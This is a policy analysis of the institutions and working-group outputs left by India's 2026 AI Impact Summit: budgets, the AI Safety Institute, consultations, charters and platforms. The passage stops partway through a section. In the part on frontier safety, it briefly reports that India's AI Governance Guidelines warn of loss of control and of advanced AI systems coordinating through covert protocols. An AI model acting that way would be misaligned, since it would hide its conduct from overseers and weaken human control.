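# What India's 2026 AI Impact Summit Left Behind in Indian Institutions

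## India's AI institutions before the summit, and how to judge what lasted

The India AI Impact Summit, an international conference on artificial intelligence (AI), opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised it under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main funding programme for AI. Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that it drew delegations from over 80 countries and about 300,000 participants.

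Ministries, academics and universities worked for about a year to prepare for the summit, through seven working groups, public consultations, research partnerships and funding announcements. Eight days before the opening, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, described the event as "a transition from dialogue to delivery" in *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Checking that description requires comparing what Indian institutions were doing in December 2026 with what they were already doing, or planning, before India took on the summit.

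### How the summits moved from safety to impact

Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, trace the summit to fears that people would misuse AI, for instance to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of it. There, AI companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models for safety evaluations, and Britain announced that a taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute to carry them out. In Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary safety commitments and 27 states agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. The Seoul hosts also added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, which critics thought diluted it. In Paris, in February 2025, France turned the discussion towards economic opportunity. The closing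 statement gave AI safety only weak recognition, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

India went further in the same direction, making safety the subject of just one of seven working groups, alongside groups on skills, science, social inclusion and economic development. Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, considers this widening from frontier risks to development a diplomatic gain because it brought in the concerns of poorer countries. The wider agenda also made the New Delhi summit less likely than Bletchley to produce new mechanisms for dealing with severe AI risks.

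India became the next host at the Paris AI Action Summit, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired. Modi offered to host the next summit in his closing remarks (*PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, 2025), and the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) reported this on 11 February 2025 as a firm announcement. President Emmanuel Macron's office confirmed it the same day, according to Odisha Bytes' *India to host next global AI summit later this year*. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, then expected the summit before the end of 2025, but it took place a year after Paris.

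That makes 11 February 2025 the baseline. The cutoff is not exact, since officials presumably knew of Modi's offer before he made it, but the New Delhi summit is very unlikely to have prompted a plan that was public months before that date.

### What India had in early 2025

MeitY is India's nodal ministry for AI, meaning the one that leads and coordinates. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a non-binding framework that MeitY issued in November 2025, describe its role as covering both the adoption and the regulation of AI. The same ministry therefore promotes the technology and advises on its limits. It does not regulate every use of AI. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, is responsible for AI in finance. The *Guidelines* also note that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

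MeitY's main instrument was the IndiaAI Mission, which the Union Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024) presents it as a five-year programme that would work through public-private partnerships. The IndiaAI Independent Business Division, a unit of the state-run Digital India Corporation, implements it. The mission's budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees; a crore is ten million). MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a written answer to Parliament of 7 February 2025, shows how the budget is divided among seven "pillars".

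| Pillar | Purpose | Budget (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Shared access to at least 10,000 graphics processors | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, trained on Indian data | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups at all stages | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and data laboratories in smaller cities | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI for health, farming, government services and similar uses | 689.05 |
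| Datasets Platform | Easier access to public-sector data | 199.55 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Responsible-AI projects, tools and guidelines | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

The Mission's budget allotted 44% to computing power and about 0.2% to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. It set aside five times as much for overheads as for safety. BharatGen, a single language-model project led from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, had separate approved funding of Rs 235.16 crore, more than eleven times the Mission's five-year safety budget. These are planned sums from the start of the programme, and a safety project might also use the Mission's processors, but they are a fair guide to the government's priorities at the time.

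The Mission had chosen eight projects under its safety pillar by December 2024. A team at IIT Jodhpur was to study machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology Raipur had a project on bias in health care systems, and other institutions took on privacy, explainability, fairness and auditing. By the end of January 2025 the Mission had opened a second call, for work on subjects such as watermarking, deepfake detection and stress testing.

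India also had an AI Safety Institute, but only as a ministerial announcement. In October 2024, Sahiba expected such a body to form part of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar (*India's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Two months later, MeitY told Parliament that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's framework, scope and operating model (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Derek O'Brien, the member who put the question, had asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate and whether the government had decided how to select its members, but MeitY's reply addressed neither point.

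Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced the institute on 30 January 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a "hub and spoke" design in which universities, research institutions and companies would join a central hub to take up projects under the safety pillar. The institute's research was to use Indian datasets and fit India's social and linguistic conditions. The institute was still only a plan. India offered to host the summit twelve days after Vaishnaw's announcement.

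Work on AI governance had begun earlier. An advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief science official, was developing a regulatory framework for AI. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, MeitY formed a subcommittee on governance guidelines on 9 November 2023, and the subcommittee published its report on 6 January 2025. The report proposed a committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, with a technical secretariat that would develop measures of accountability and build a database of AI incidents. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) welcomed the coordinating committee in principle. It had more reservations about the secretariat, because India could use incident databases that other organisations already maintained, and it called for checks and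 balances on both bodies.

### What counts as frontier safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A model can therefore be frontier one year and not the next. Size alone does not determine whether a model is frontier, but it gives some sense of India's position. At the summit, the Indian start-up Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Rai describes it as the largest model anyone had trained from scratch in India, though smaller than ChatGPT or Gemini.

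Frontier safety means work to test for, prevent or limit severe harm from frontier AI, such as major cyberattacks, biological misuse or loss of human control. For example, a company might give a government laboratory a new model before release so that biologists there can see whether it gives them usable help in making a weapon. If it does, the company would add safeguards or hold the model back. At Bletchley, companies promised early access for evaluations of this general kind.

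Much of what Indian officials call "safe and trusted AI" is not frontier safety. The Raipur project is one example. It may well be more useful to Indian hospitals than any test for bioweapons, since a biased diagnostic tool can hurt many patients, but counting it as frontier safety would make the question of whether frontier safety has a foothold trivial. Some projects could count either way. One of the eight original projects, at the private university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, was a framework for transparency and risk assessment in large language models. Such a framework counts only if its users test for severe harms, not just for fairness or accuracy.

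### Four tests of what outlasted the summit

Official wording is a poor guide to whether an institution exists. In November 2025 the *India AI Governance Guidelines* called the AI Safety Institute "recently established", but in February 2026 the Press Information Bureau wrote that India "is establishing" it. Four tests are more reliable, and they apply equally to a committee, a research programme, a fund or a published tool.

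- *The order test.* A formal order or other legal basis creates the thing or assigns its task. A government order, a notification, a statute or a signed agreement is enough. A recommendation, a speech or a press release is not.
- *The resources test.* It has money or staff: a sum that someone has actually committed to it, or people in post. An investment pledge does not pass until money follows.
- *The output test.* It has produced something with a date after February 2026, such as a report, a tool, a decision, a grant or a recorded meeting. Launches at the summit itself do not count.
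- *The causation test.* There is evidence that the summit caused it or hastened it.

The test results should be considered together. A committee with a government order but no staff or output exists only formally, while a research group without an order may still do useful work on a grant. An institution that passes every test except causation is real, but the summit deserves no credit for it. If nobody can point to an order or a budget, the fair verdict is "not shown" rather than "failed", because ministries also hold documents they have not published.

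The causation test is the hardest to pass because so many of the plans predate the summit. The Mission had its five-year budget eleven months before India became host, so it would have kept funding processors, fellowships and safety grants in 2026 without the summit. The proposal for an interministerial committee came five weeks before Modi offered to host. The ministry had held its consultation on the Safety Institute by December 2024, so if Vaishnaw timed the institute's announcement for Paris, that would explain only the date.

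The summit more plausibly hastened institutional changes than created them, but hastening is harder to prove, as the AI Governance Guidelines illustrate. MeitY appointed the drafting committee in July 2025, after India had become host, and published the guidelines three months before the summit. In them, the committee urged India to "deliver tangible outcomes" as host. The deadline may well have sped up the work. But MeitY had been working on the subject since 2023, and IndiaAI records that public consultation on the earlier report closed on 27 February 2025, so the guidelines could have been finished by the end of that year without the summit.

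Sequence alone is weak evidence that the summit caused a change, and it is weaker still for changes made well after February 2026, when other events could have prompted them. Better evidence would be a timetable that officials moved forward after February 2025, a commitment that first appeared in a summit document and that a ministry later carried out, or testimony from someone involved that the summit made a decision possible.

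### Three levels of a frontier-safety foothold

An institution can pass all four tests and have nothing to do with frontier safety. Whether frontier safety gained a place in India is a separate question, and the answer can fall at one of three levels.

- *Mention in policy.* An official Indian policy document names a severe risk from frontier AI, or calls for work on one.
- *Formal mandate.* An order or law gives a named Indian body the task of testing for, preventing or limiting such harm.
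- *Working capacity.* An Indian institution can in practice test frontier models for such harm, or restrict their release or use. Testing takes skilled staff and sufficient access to the models; restriction takes a legal power and the means to enforce it.

India reached the level of mention before the summit, with the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. Its representatives had earlier stressed the need for a shared understanding of frontier risks at Bletchley, but that was a diplomatic position, not domestic policy. The Guidelines list loss of control among six categories of AI risk, warn that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols, and recommend human oversight at critical decision points, with circuit breakers and automatic checks where systems act too fast for people to follow. They also recommend that the AI Safety Institute test and evaluate AI systems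 for risks. That recommendation stays at the level of mention because the Guidelines are not binding and the term "risks" covers bias as well as bioweapons.

A government can give a body a mandate to evaluate frontier models without the staff to do so, while a university laboratory could have the capacity to run serious tests without any mandate. Testing capacity also depends on access to the models, which is fragile when it rests on a company's promise, as it did at Bletchley. If the company withdraws that access, a tester may be unable to examine new models before release, even if it keeps its mandate and staff.

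## Public consultations and pre-summit events

Almost four months after Modi offered to host the summit, MeitY asked the public what the event should cover. The consultation ran from 6 to 30 June 2025 on MyGov, the government's website for public comment. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) contained one open request for suggestions about the summit's "themes, outcomes, priorities, and more", rather than a questionnaire. The consultation drew 645 posts, which anyone could read on the same page.

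Fewer than 645 people took part, because one contributor posted the same proposals three times and the list includes every copy. The posts vary widely. A start-up founder promoted software for clearing the backlog in India's courts, and another contributor complained about a fraud unrelated to AI. Others were closer to policy briefs. One contributor wanted an algorithmic impact assessment tool like Canada's and a code of conduct for generative AI. The Dialogue, an Indian policy group, attached a plan for the summit and the months before it.

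MeitY had already settled the general direction. The page's introduction described a summit about inclusive growth, social development and a healthier planet, which is close to "People, Planet and Progress", the three principles that later framed the event. A post's resemblance to the final agenda is therefore weak evidence that the post influenced it.

### Meetings with organisations

MeitY consulted organisations separately and seems to have started before it consulted the public. One MyGov contributor described a session with start-ups on 7 June 2025, the day after the public consultation opened, as the third stakeholder consultation for the summit.

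On 25 June, Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, joined a closed-door discussion with academics, companies and civil society groups at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference held that year in Norway. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, organised the discussion with the UN's technology office. Participants discussed what India could learn from earlier summits and how it could include more people in its own.

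By early January 2026, MeitY put the number of organisations consulted at more than 500. The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’* covers at length the press briefing where the ministry gave this figure and mentioned further sessions in Tokyo, New York and Paris. MeitY did not name the 500 organisations at the briefing, so the total gives little indication of which interests it heard. In Storyboard18's *Media, entertainment and gaming sectors kept out of India AI Impact Summit*, executives from television networks and digital platforms said nobody had formally invited them or their industry bodies to the discussions, and the ministry did not comment.

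### Regional conferences with state governments

The government planned eight regional conferences for October 2025 to January 2026, with state governments and academic institutions as partners. Digital India's *Regional AI Conference at Shillong* lists the hosts as Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Kerala and Telangana. The Press Information Bureau still gave the number as eight on 15 January 2026, but NeGD's *From States to Summit* later counted seven. Telangana, whose capital, Hyderabad, is one of India's main technology centres, had dropped out.

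Meghalaya held the first event in the series, in Shillong in early December. Gujarat followed on 11 December with a conference on AI in government. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Mission and Government of Gujarat hosting the Regional Conclave on AI* (2025) names IIT Gandhinagar as a partner. Some states also held events outside the series. Digital India's *Uttarakhand AI Impact Summit 2025 in Dehradun* records that Uttarakhand's information technology department ran its own "AI Impact Summit" there on 17 October, with the IndiaAI Mission as co-host.

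Officials promised that these conferences would directly inform the summit's agenda and outcomes, but state governments used them largely to announce initiatives. *Government organises seven regional AI conferences to power India’s AI vision* lists eleven results, and ten of them are programmes, agreements, portals or demonstrations. Rajasthan launched an AI policy, for example, and Uttar Pradesh announced a state-funded AI Mission. The eleventh is a promise that regional recommendations would go to the summit, with no description of them.

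### Officially listed pre-summit events

IndiaAI invited governments, universities, companies, think tanks and civil society groups anywhere in the world to propose official pre-summit events, to be held between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026. Workshops, panels and hackathons qualified, but purely online events did not. Successful applicants could use the summit's branding but were not guaranteed a route into its negotiations.

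MeitY counted about 300 pre-summit events by early January, including 57 across more than 25 countries. The Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank, held 22. Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, ran one of the larger events with the Ministry of External Affairs on 10 and 11 December. According to Carnegie India (2025), over 200 people joined the closed sessions and more than 1,200 attended the public ones in person or online.

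The total of 300 overstates how much new activity the summit generated. The pre-summit events that Lele and Pradhan name include the 22nd annual health summit of the Confederation of Indian Industry and the 2025 Mozilla Festival, both part of established series. Other events took place only because India was hosting the summit. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups and academics, held seven of these with the Centre for Communication Governance, in cities from Buenos Aires to Cape Town. The Indian government accredited four of the seven.

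### How far the input travelled

At its January briefing, MeitY credited the consultations with shaping the themes of the seven working groups. The MyGov posts and early meetings may have done so, but the regional conferences and pre-summit events probably did not, because IndiaAI's call for such events already listed all seven themes. By then, participants could hope to influence at most the working groups' drafts or the final declaration. Carnegie India sought to influence the drafts, while Observer Research Foundation's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* expresses the hope that its findings would contribute to the declaration.

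Someone had to turn the hundreds of comments and events into material drafters could use. MeitY may have done this internally, but more than a year after the consultation closed, the MyGov page showed the original posts with no summary or official reply. The event hosts did this work themselves. The Observer Research Foundation compiled the recommendations from its 22 meetings. Mago and Tewari sorted the views from the Global Network Initiative's meetings under five of the summit's seven themes and added sections on participation and the role of the Global South.

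In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026), Hickok, Mohan and colleagues fault the whole summit series for lacking a standard process for receiving and combining such contributions. They work for the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, so they have an interest in better access, but they also spent a year trying to use the channels they criticise.

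In a submission on MyGov, Bilal Mohamed of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, proposed three themes for the summit: technologies that protect privacy, companies' internal governance of AI, and the safety of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). Mohamed also offered to discuss them with MeitY.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* describes two events the organisation held with Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association. The first, a pre-summit event in New Delhi on 20 January 2026, was about sandboxes, controlled settings in which regulators or companies test products before wider use. One panel discussed how to test AI agents in them, and MeitY's S. Krishnan gave the closing interview. The second was a panel at the summit in February, with speakers from Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

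The forum got the relevant official's attention and a place on the programme, but nothing connects either to its MyGov post. Any organisation could apply to host an event, and the forum's account of the summit does not mention the post. "Safe and Trusted AI" became a working-group theme, but the IndiaAI Mission had used that name for a funding pillar since 2024.

The expert engagement groups that the government set up for the summit offer a better lead. Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* reports that the Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance contributed to two of these groups, and that their contributions helped inform voluntary commitments on multilingual AI that companies made at the summit. This is the contributors' own account, and "helping inform" could mean anything from drafting a clause to commenting in a meeting, but it does identify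 both a channel and an output.

### Who had access, and who objected

Civil society groups had a good deal of access to the summit and the events around it. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* notes that this was the first summit in the series not to be invitation-only. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance paid for about 50 experts, most of them from poorer countries, to travel to New Delhi. Their public conference on 17 February, an official satellite event, drew over 400 participants. The two organisations say their year of contact with the government helped make it more open to outside participation.

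Hickok and colleagues report that civil society could not attend on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Security could explain a shorter guest list that day, but not why it included technology companies and excluded their critics. Hickok and colleagues also argue that the government set the terms of civil society's participation without negotiating them, and that little of what the groups discussed reached the people deciding on outcomes.

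Other assessments were harsher. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) called engagement with civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". Its complaint was about a lack of strong engagement on rights, including with people whom AI systems harm, rather than a lack of any consultation. The year of meetings and accredited events before the summit mostly brought together professionals. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* draws on a mapping of the summit's official and side events by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, to argue that talk of "democratising" AI had not given more room to privacy, discrimination and other rights questions.

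The summit was also supposed to amplify the Global South, but *India AI Impact Summit*, by the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA, describes African civil society, academics and business leaders as largely sidelined. It counts only 11 African countries among those that endorsed the declaration. It suggests two possible reasons, poor consultation or an agenda that did not match African priorities, though the count alone does not show which applies.

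AI safety researchers were present throughout. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras held a conclave on safe and trusted AI on 11 December 2025, and the Centre for Communication Governance had organised a discussion on putting AI safety into practice a month earlier. At the summit, AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes international coordination on advanced AI, called for governments to act before AI reaches destabilising capabilities, according to CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit*. The main dispute over safety concerned the summit's priorities. In a June 2026 podcast (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who led the Safe and Trusted AI working group, rejected the charge that India had set frontier risks aside.

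The government publicly answered complaints about access mostly by pointing to the turnout. Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that, at the closing press conference, Vaishnaw stressed the unprecedented participation of AI companies, start-ups and world leaders. MeitY does not appear to have explained publicly why it kept civil society out on the leaders' day.

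### What continued after February 2026

None of the government's consultation channels for the summit is known to have continued. The MyGov consultation closed in June 2025, and the period for official pre-summit events ended on 31 January 2026. There does not seem to have been a second round of regional conferences. The site hosting Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* lists a public "Ask Our Experts" session on the summit's outcomes for 27 March 2026, but that was a single session held after the decisions. Whatever their value before the summit, none of these channels passes the output test as a means of consultation.

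MeitY also consults on draft regulation independently of the summit, and digital-rights groups have similar complaints about those consultations. After a meeting on amendments to the rules for online platforms, the Internet Freedom Foundation told The Federal (*IT rules amendment*) that only three or four civil society organisations had attended. Industry representatives also attended, although the ministry had already held a separate meeting for them. The consultation on an AI law that the government promised in October 2026 would also be a new exercise.

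The state programmes have a better chance of lasting. Meghalaya signed an agreement for two Data and AI Labs, or training facilities, according to ANI's *IndiaAI, MeitY, Meghalaya Government Host First Regional AI Conference in Shillong*. Madhya Pradesh signed one for 30, as Construction World's *MP Hosts Regional AI Impact Conference In Bhopal* reports. Those agreements pass the order test. The available sources don't show whether the labs have opened, or any work by Uttar Pradesh's AI Mission after February 2026. Uttar Pradesh promised funding for its mission but gave no figure, so the mission does not yet pass the resources test.

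The summit probably deserves little credit for the labs. The IndiaAI Mission's skills budget already covered data laboratories in smaller cities, and Lele and Pradhan report that a government training institute had identified 27 labs by October 2025, before the first regional conference in Shillong. The conferences may have helped individual states secure labs sooner. They are a little more likely to have influenced the Rajasthan policy and the Uttar Pradesh mission, since a conference with national ministers gives a state government a reason to have something ready, but either state could have acted without one.

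The pre-summit work that has most clearly continued is outside government, in a project run by the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance. After the summit, they held a debrief for non-governmental groups and published *Reflections and Recommendations*, which recommends that future hosts help participants with visas and travel and check what happened to earlier commitments. The project has staff and sponsors, and it passes the output test. Much of its early work was on India's summit, but it now focuses on the next one, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

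## The seven working groups and their outputs

Seven working groups, one for each theme, prepared what the summit would announce. Governments and international organisations took part, and India chaired all seven with co-chairs from other countries. The groups produced a charter, several platforms for sharing resources, a network of research institutions and some guidance documents. Almost all of these are explicitly voluntary, and the summit's declaration makes no one responsible for maintaining them.

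### Themes, chairs and co-chairs

MeitY organised the themes around the summit's three principles, which it called Sutras. In its background note for the summit, IndiaAI described one of them, Progress, partly as wider access to datasets and computing power. This access became the subject of the Democratizing AI Resources group. IndiaAI had chosen all seven themes by around August 2025, when it invited proposals for pre-summit events.

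The themes also resemble the pillars of the IndiaAI Mission, so at least four of the seven groups dealt internationally with something MeitY was already funding at home. This makes it easy to mistake older programmes for results of the summit. In its description of the groups on 8 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau listed Indian achievements under each theme but no outputs of the working groups. Under Democratising AI Resources, for example, it listed a portal offering more than 38,000 graphics processors and a library of over 7,400 datasets, both of which belong to the Mission.

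Three of the Indian chairs were secretaries, the civil servants who head central government ministries and departments. IndiaAI gave the groups their own web pages. Its *Science Working Group* and *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* pages name the chairs and co-chairs and have a form for public suggestions of up to 2,000 characters.

| Working group | Indian chair | Co-chairs | In-person meeting (January 2026) | Output |
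|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam, former chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Not confirmed | Guwahati, 5–6 January | Reskilling principles; workforce playbook |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal, Chief Secretary, Maharashtra | Switzerland, Nigeria | Hyderabad, 16 January | Platform for sharing knowledge |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Not confirmed | Chennai, 10 January | Trusted AI Commons; guidance note |
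| Science | Abhay Karandikar, Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore | Mumbai, 8 January | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, Secretary, Ministry of Power | France | Bengaluru, 20 January | Guiding principles; infrastructure playbook |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg, Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya | Not confirmed | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI; MAITRI platform |
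| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh, Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Netherlands, Indonesia | Lucknow, 12 January | Global AI Impact Commons |

Without a permanent secretariat, follow-up was likely to depend on the institutions the chairs worked for. Karandikar ran a department that funds scientific research, and Ghosh had set up a technology team at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Other chairs were less well placed to follow up. Digital India's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* already describes Sitharam as a former head of the technical-education regulator, and Aggarwal was the top civil servant of a single state. Garg's ministry produces India's official statistics, but the processors his group hoped to share come through MeitY's Mission.

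### From issue notes to a declaration

A summit secretariat at MeitY ran the process. It wrote an issue note for each group, setting out the problem and questions for discussion, and Indian embassies sent the note to other governments with an invitation to a first virtual meeting. Governments could then comment in writing. The groups were to meet again online and once in hybrid form while the organisers turned the comments into drafts.

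In November 2025, every group was due to hold at least three virtual meetings and one hybrid meeting by the end of December. The Inclusion group scheduled its first virtual meeting for 17 November, and the Embassy of India in Lima posted the invitation only two days earlier (*Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026*, 2025). The hybrid meetings ran late, and six of the seven groups met in person between 5 and 20 January. The last of these meetings, in Bengaluru, took place 30 days before the declaration. It is unclear whether every group held its three virtual meetings.

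The delay mattered because the main outputs were taking shape before most of the in-person meetings. On 10 December, Ghosh and Garg reviewed their groups' work at a closed session that Carnegie India organised. By then they had an "Impact Commons" and a "Charter for AI Diffusion" to discuss, and both names were close to the final ones. Participants in Lucknow a month later could still suggest changes to the Commons, but it was probably too late to argue for something other than a commons.

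The January meetings were also partly conferences. *From Scale to Resilience* (2026), an account by KIAC, an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Science, describes a Bengaluru programme that included a public auditorium event, which opened with dignitaries lighting a lamp. In Guwahati, state officials and the head of the local IIT gave opening addresses. Such events can bring in useful expertise, but governments probably did little drafting at them.

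Some organisations outside government reached the chairs directly. IT for Change's *AI development in India* records that the Indian civil society organisation joined consultations held by the chairs of three working groups: Human Capital; Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency; and Democratizing AI Resources.

It is harder to judge how many governments took an active part. The Press Information Bureau said the groups engaged over 100 countries, while Garg's group had just over 30, plus several international organisations. The larger figure presumably covers all seven groups and could include countries that joined only one call.

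The groups presented their results on the third day of the summit. The New Delhi declaration, dated 19 February, then included a short passage on each theme. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. That is up from 88 at the close of the summit, according to an official release quoted in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The list includes the United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement, as well as China and Russia.

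India won this support with very noncommittal wording. The signatories mostly "take note of" the groups' outputs, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without approving it or promising to act. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, says the non-binding approach made it easier for very different countries to join. That seems right, but the piece also wrongly describes the Charter as committing nations to expand affordable access to AI, even though the declaration calls the Charter "voluntary and non-binding".

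Nigeria was one of the three countries that led the Inclusion group, but surprisingly it has not endorsed the text that presents the group's work. Every other co-chair in the table has. Nigeria may have had a procedural reason, and it could still be added, since the list has grown before.

### Principles and playbooks

Two groups mainly produced documents, which are the easiest outputs to keep because they can survive without staff, but also the easiest to forget.

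The Human Capital group wrote voluntary principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce. AI Spectrum India's *MeitY, IndiaAI, Government of Assam and IIT Guwahati Convene Human Capital Working* reports that speakers in Guwahati argued for lifelong learning over conventional training courses. The declaration presents the two documents as support for participants preparing for an AI-driven economy. It includes no request for governments to adopt them, and no ministry or agency is responsible for updating the playbook. India's own training programmes under the Mission have a budget and would continue even without the playbook.

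The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency group dealt with AI's energy and water use. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* cites a projection that data centres will use nearly 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, and it proposes smaller models and more efficient computing. The group produced the Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative, and Efficient Artificial Intelligence and the Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure.

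The declaration endorses the principles more strongly than any other output of the seven groups. The signatories recognise that the principles "would guide us" towards efficient AI, rather than merely taking note of them. But the declaration sets no target for energy use, and the principles have no arrangement for reporting progress. Indian policy was also pushing energy use up. Under the heading of efficient AI, the Press Information Bureau listed a projected rise in India's data-centre capacity from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030. Efficient models could reduce the energy needed for each task, but a nearly tenfold expansion would outweigh most such savings.

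The Ministry of Power could plausibly look after this work, since its secretary chaired the group. It would be a stronger candidate if the principles specified actions for data-centre operators or electricity suppliers. A dedicated budget, a secretariat and any use after February 2026 remain "not shown" for both groups' documents.

### Platforms and a research network

Platforms and networks need more upkeep. Users will stop coming unless someone checks submissions, answers members' questions and pays for the site. The declaration does not assign these jobs for any of the platforms or networks.

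The Global AI Impact Commons, from the Economic Growth group, is meant to collect successful uses of AI so that people elsewhere can copy and expand them. It addresses a familiar problem in which a tool works in one district or hospital, the pilot ends, and another country pays to develop the same thing from scratch. In their discussion at the December session, Ghosh and Garg favoured "impact stories" over lists of projects. Each would explain the original problem, the results, the difficulties and how others could repeat the work.

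NITI Aayog runs a very similar service for India. Its Frontier Tech Repository, which comes from the technology hub that Ghosh designed, has over 200 stories, each covering the problem, the technology, the measured result and how to replicate it. NITI Aayog would be a natural host for the Commons because it already has a method and some content, but it has no published mandate to run an international version.

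It is also unclear how much of the Commons was working after the summit. NeGD (2026), a MeitY agency for digital government, reported in April that the summit had launched it, but described it as "envisioned as a dynamic repository", so the launch may have been of a finished site or only an announcement. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection from the same month, treated the Commons as a flagship outcome of the summit. This shows that it mattered to the organisers and to Indian policy researchers, but not that anyone had used it to copy a project.

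The Inclusion group's platform was at an earlier stage. The signatories took note only of its "development", and the declaration does not name it. The Asia Group calls it the AI for Social Empowerment Platform. Its purpose is to exchange knowledge and "scalable practices" that help more people benefit from AI. That overlaps heavily with the Impact Commons. For example, a voice assistant that helps farmers claim benefits in their own language could go on either. Two platforms make sense if they serve different users, but each needs its own editors and budget, and no budget has been publicly identified for either.

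Aggarwal chaired the group's Hyderabad meeting as chief secretary of Maharashtra, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Pushes Inclusive AI Ahead of Impact Summit 2026*. Maharashtra could contribute examples, but it has no obvious reason to run a platform for other countries. Switzerland has more reason to, as co-chair and the next summit host.

The Science group chose a network of institutions rather than a library of projects. Scientists and officials met at IIT Bombay on 8 January, where the group set out a vision of open and equitable scientific collaboration, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). The resulting International Network of AI for Science Institutions is supposed to connect researchers and pool their capabilities.

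Singapore, one of the co-chairs, described the network more fully in a factsheet from its digital ministry, MDDI, *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The network is to share examples and good practice, help members pool resources, and encourage research partnerships and "funding linkages". It would add a "connective layer" to existing programmes. The wording suggests the network will help institutions find money rather than give out its own grants.

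That modest design gives the network an advantage over the two platforms. Universities and laboratories have their own staff and budgets, so a few willing members could begin exchanging data or researchers without waiting for a central office. India's Department of Science and Technology and Singapore's government could each support such work. A membership list, a joint project or a first meeting after February 2026 would show that the network is more than a group of institutions that like the idea, but none has been publicly confirmed.

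The Safe and Trusted AI group's main output, the Trusted AI Commons, is another shared platform, in this case for technical tools and tests.

### The Charter and MAITRI, from first meeting to late 2026

The Democratizing AI Resources group left the most detailed record. It held its first virtual meeting on 6 November 2025. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* (2025) scheduled 90 minutes, including 55 for open discussion. Governments then had one week to send written comments.

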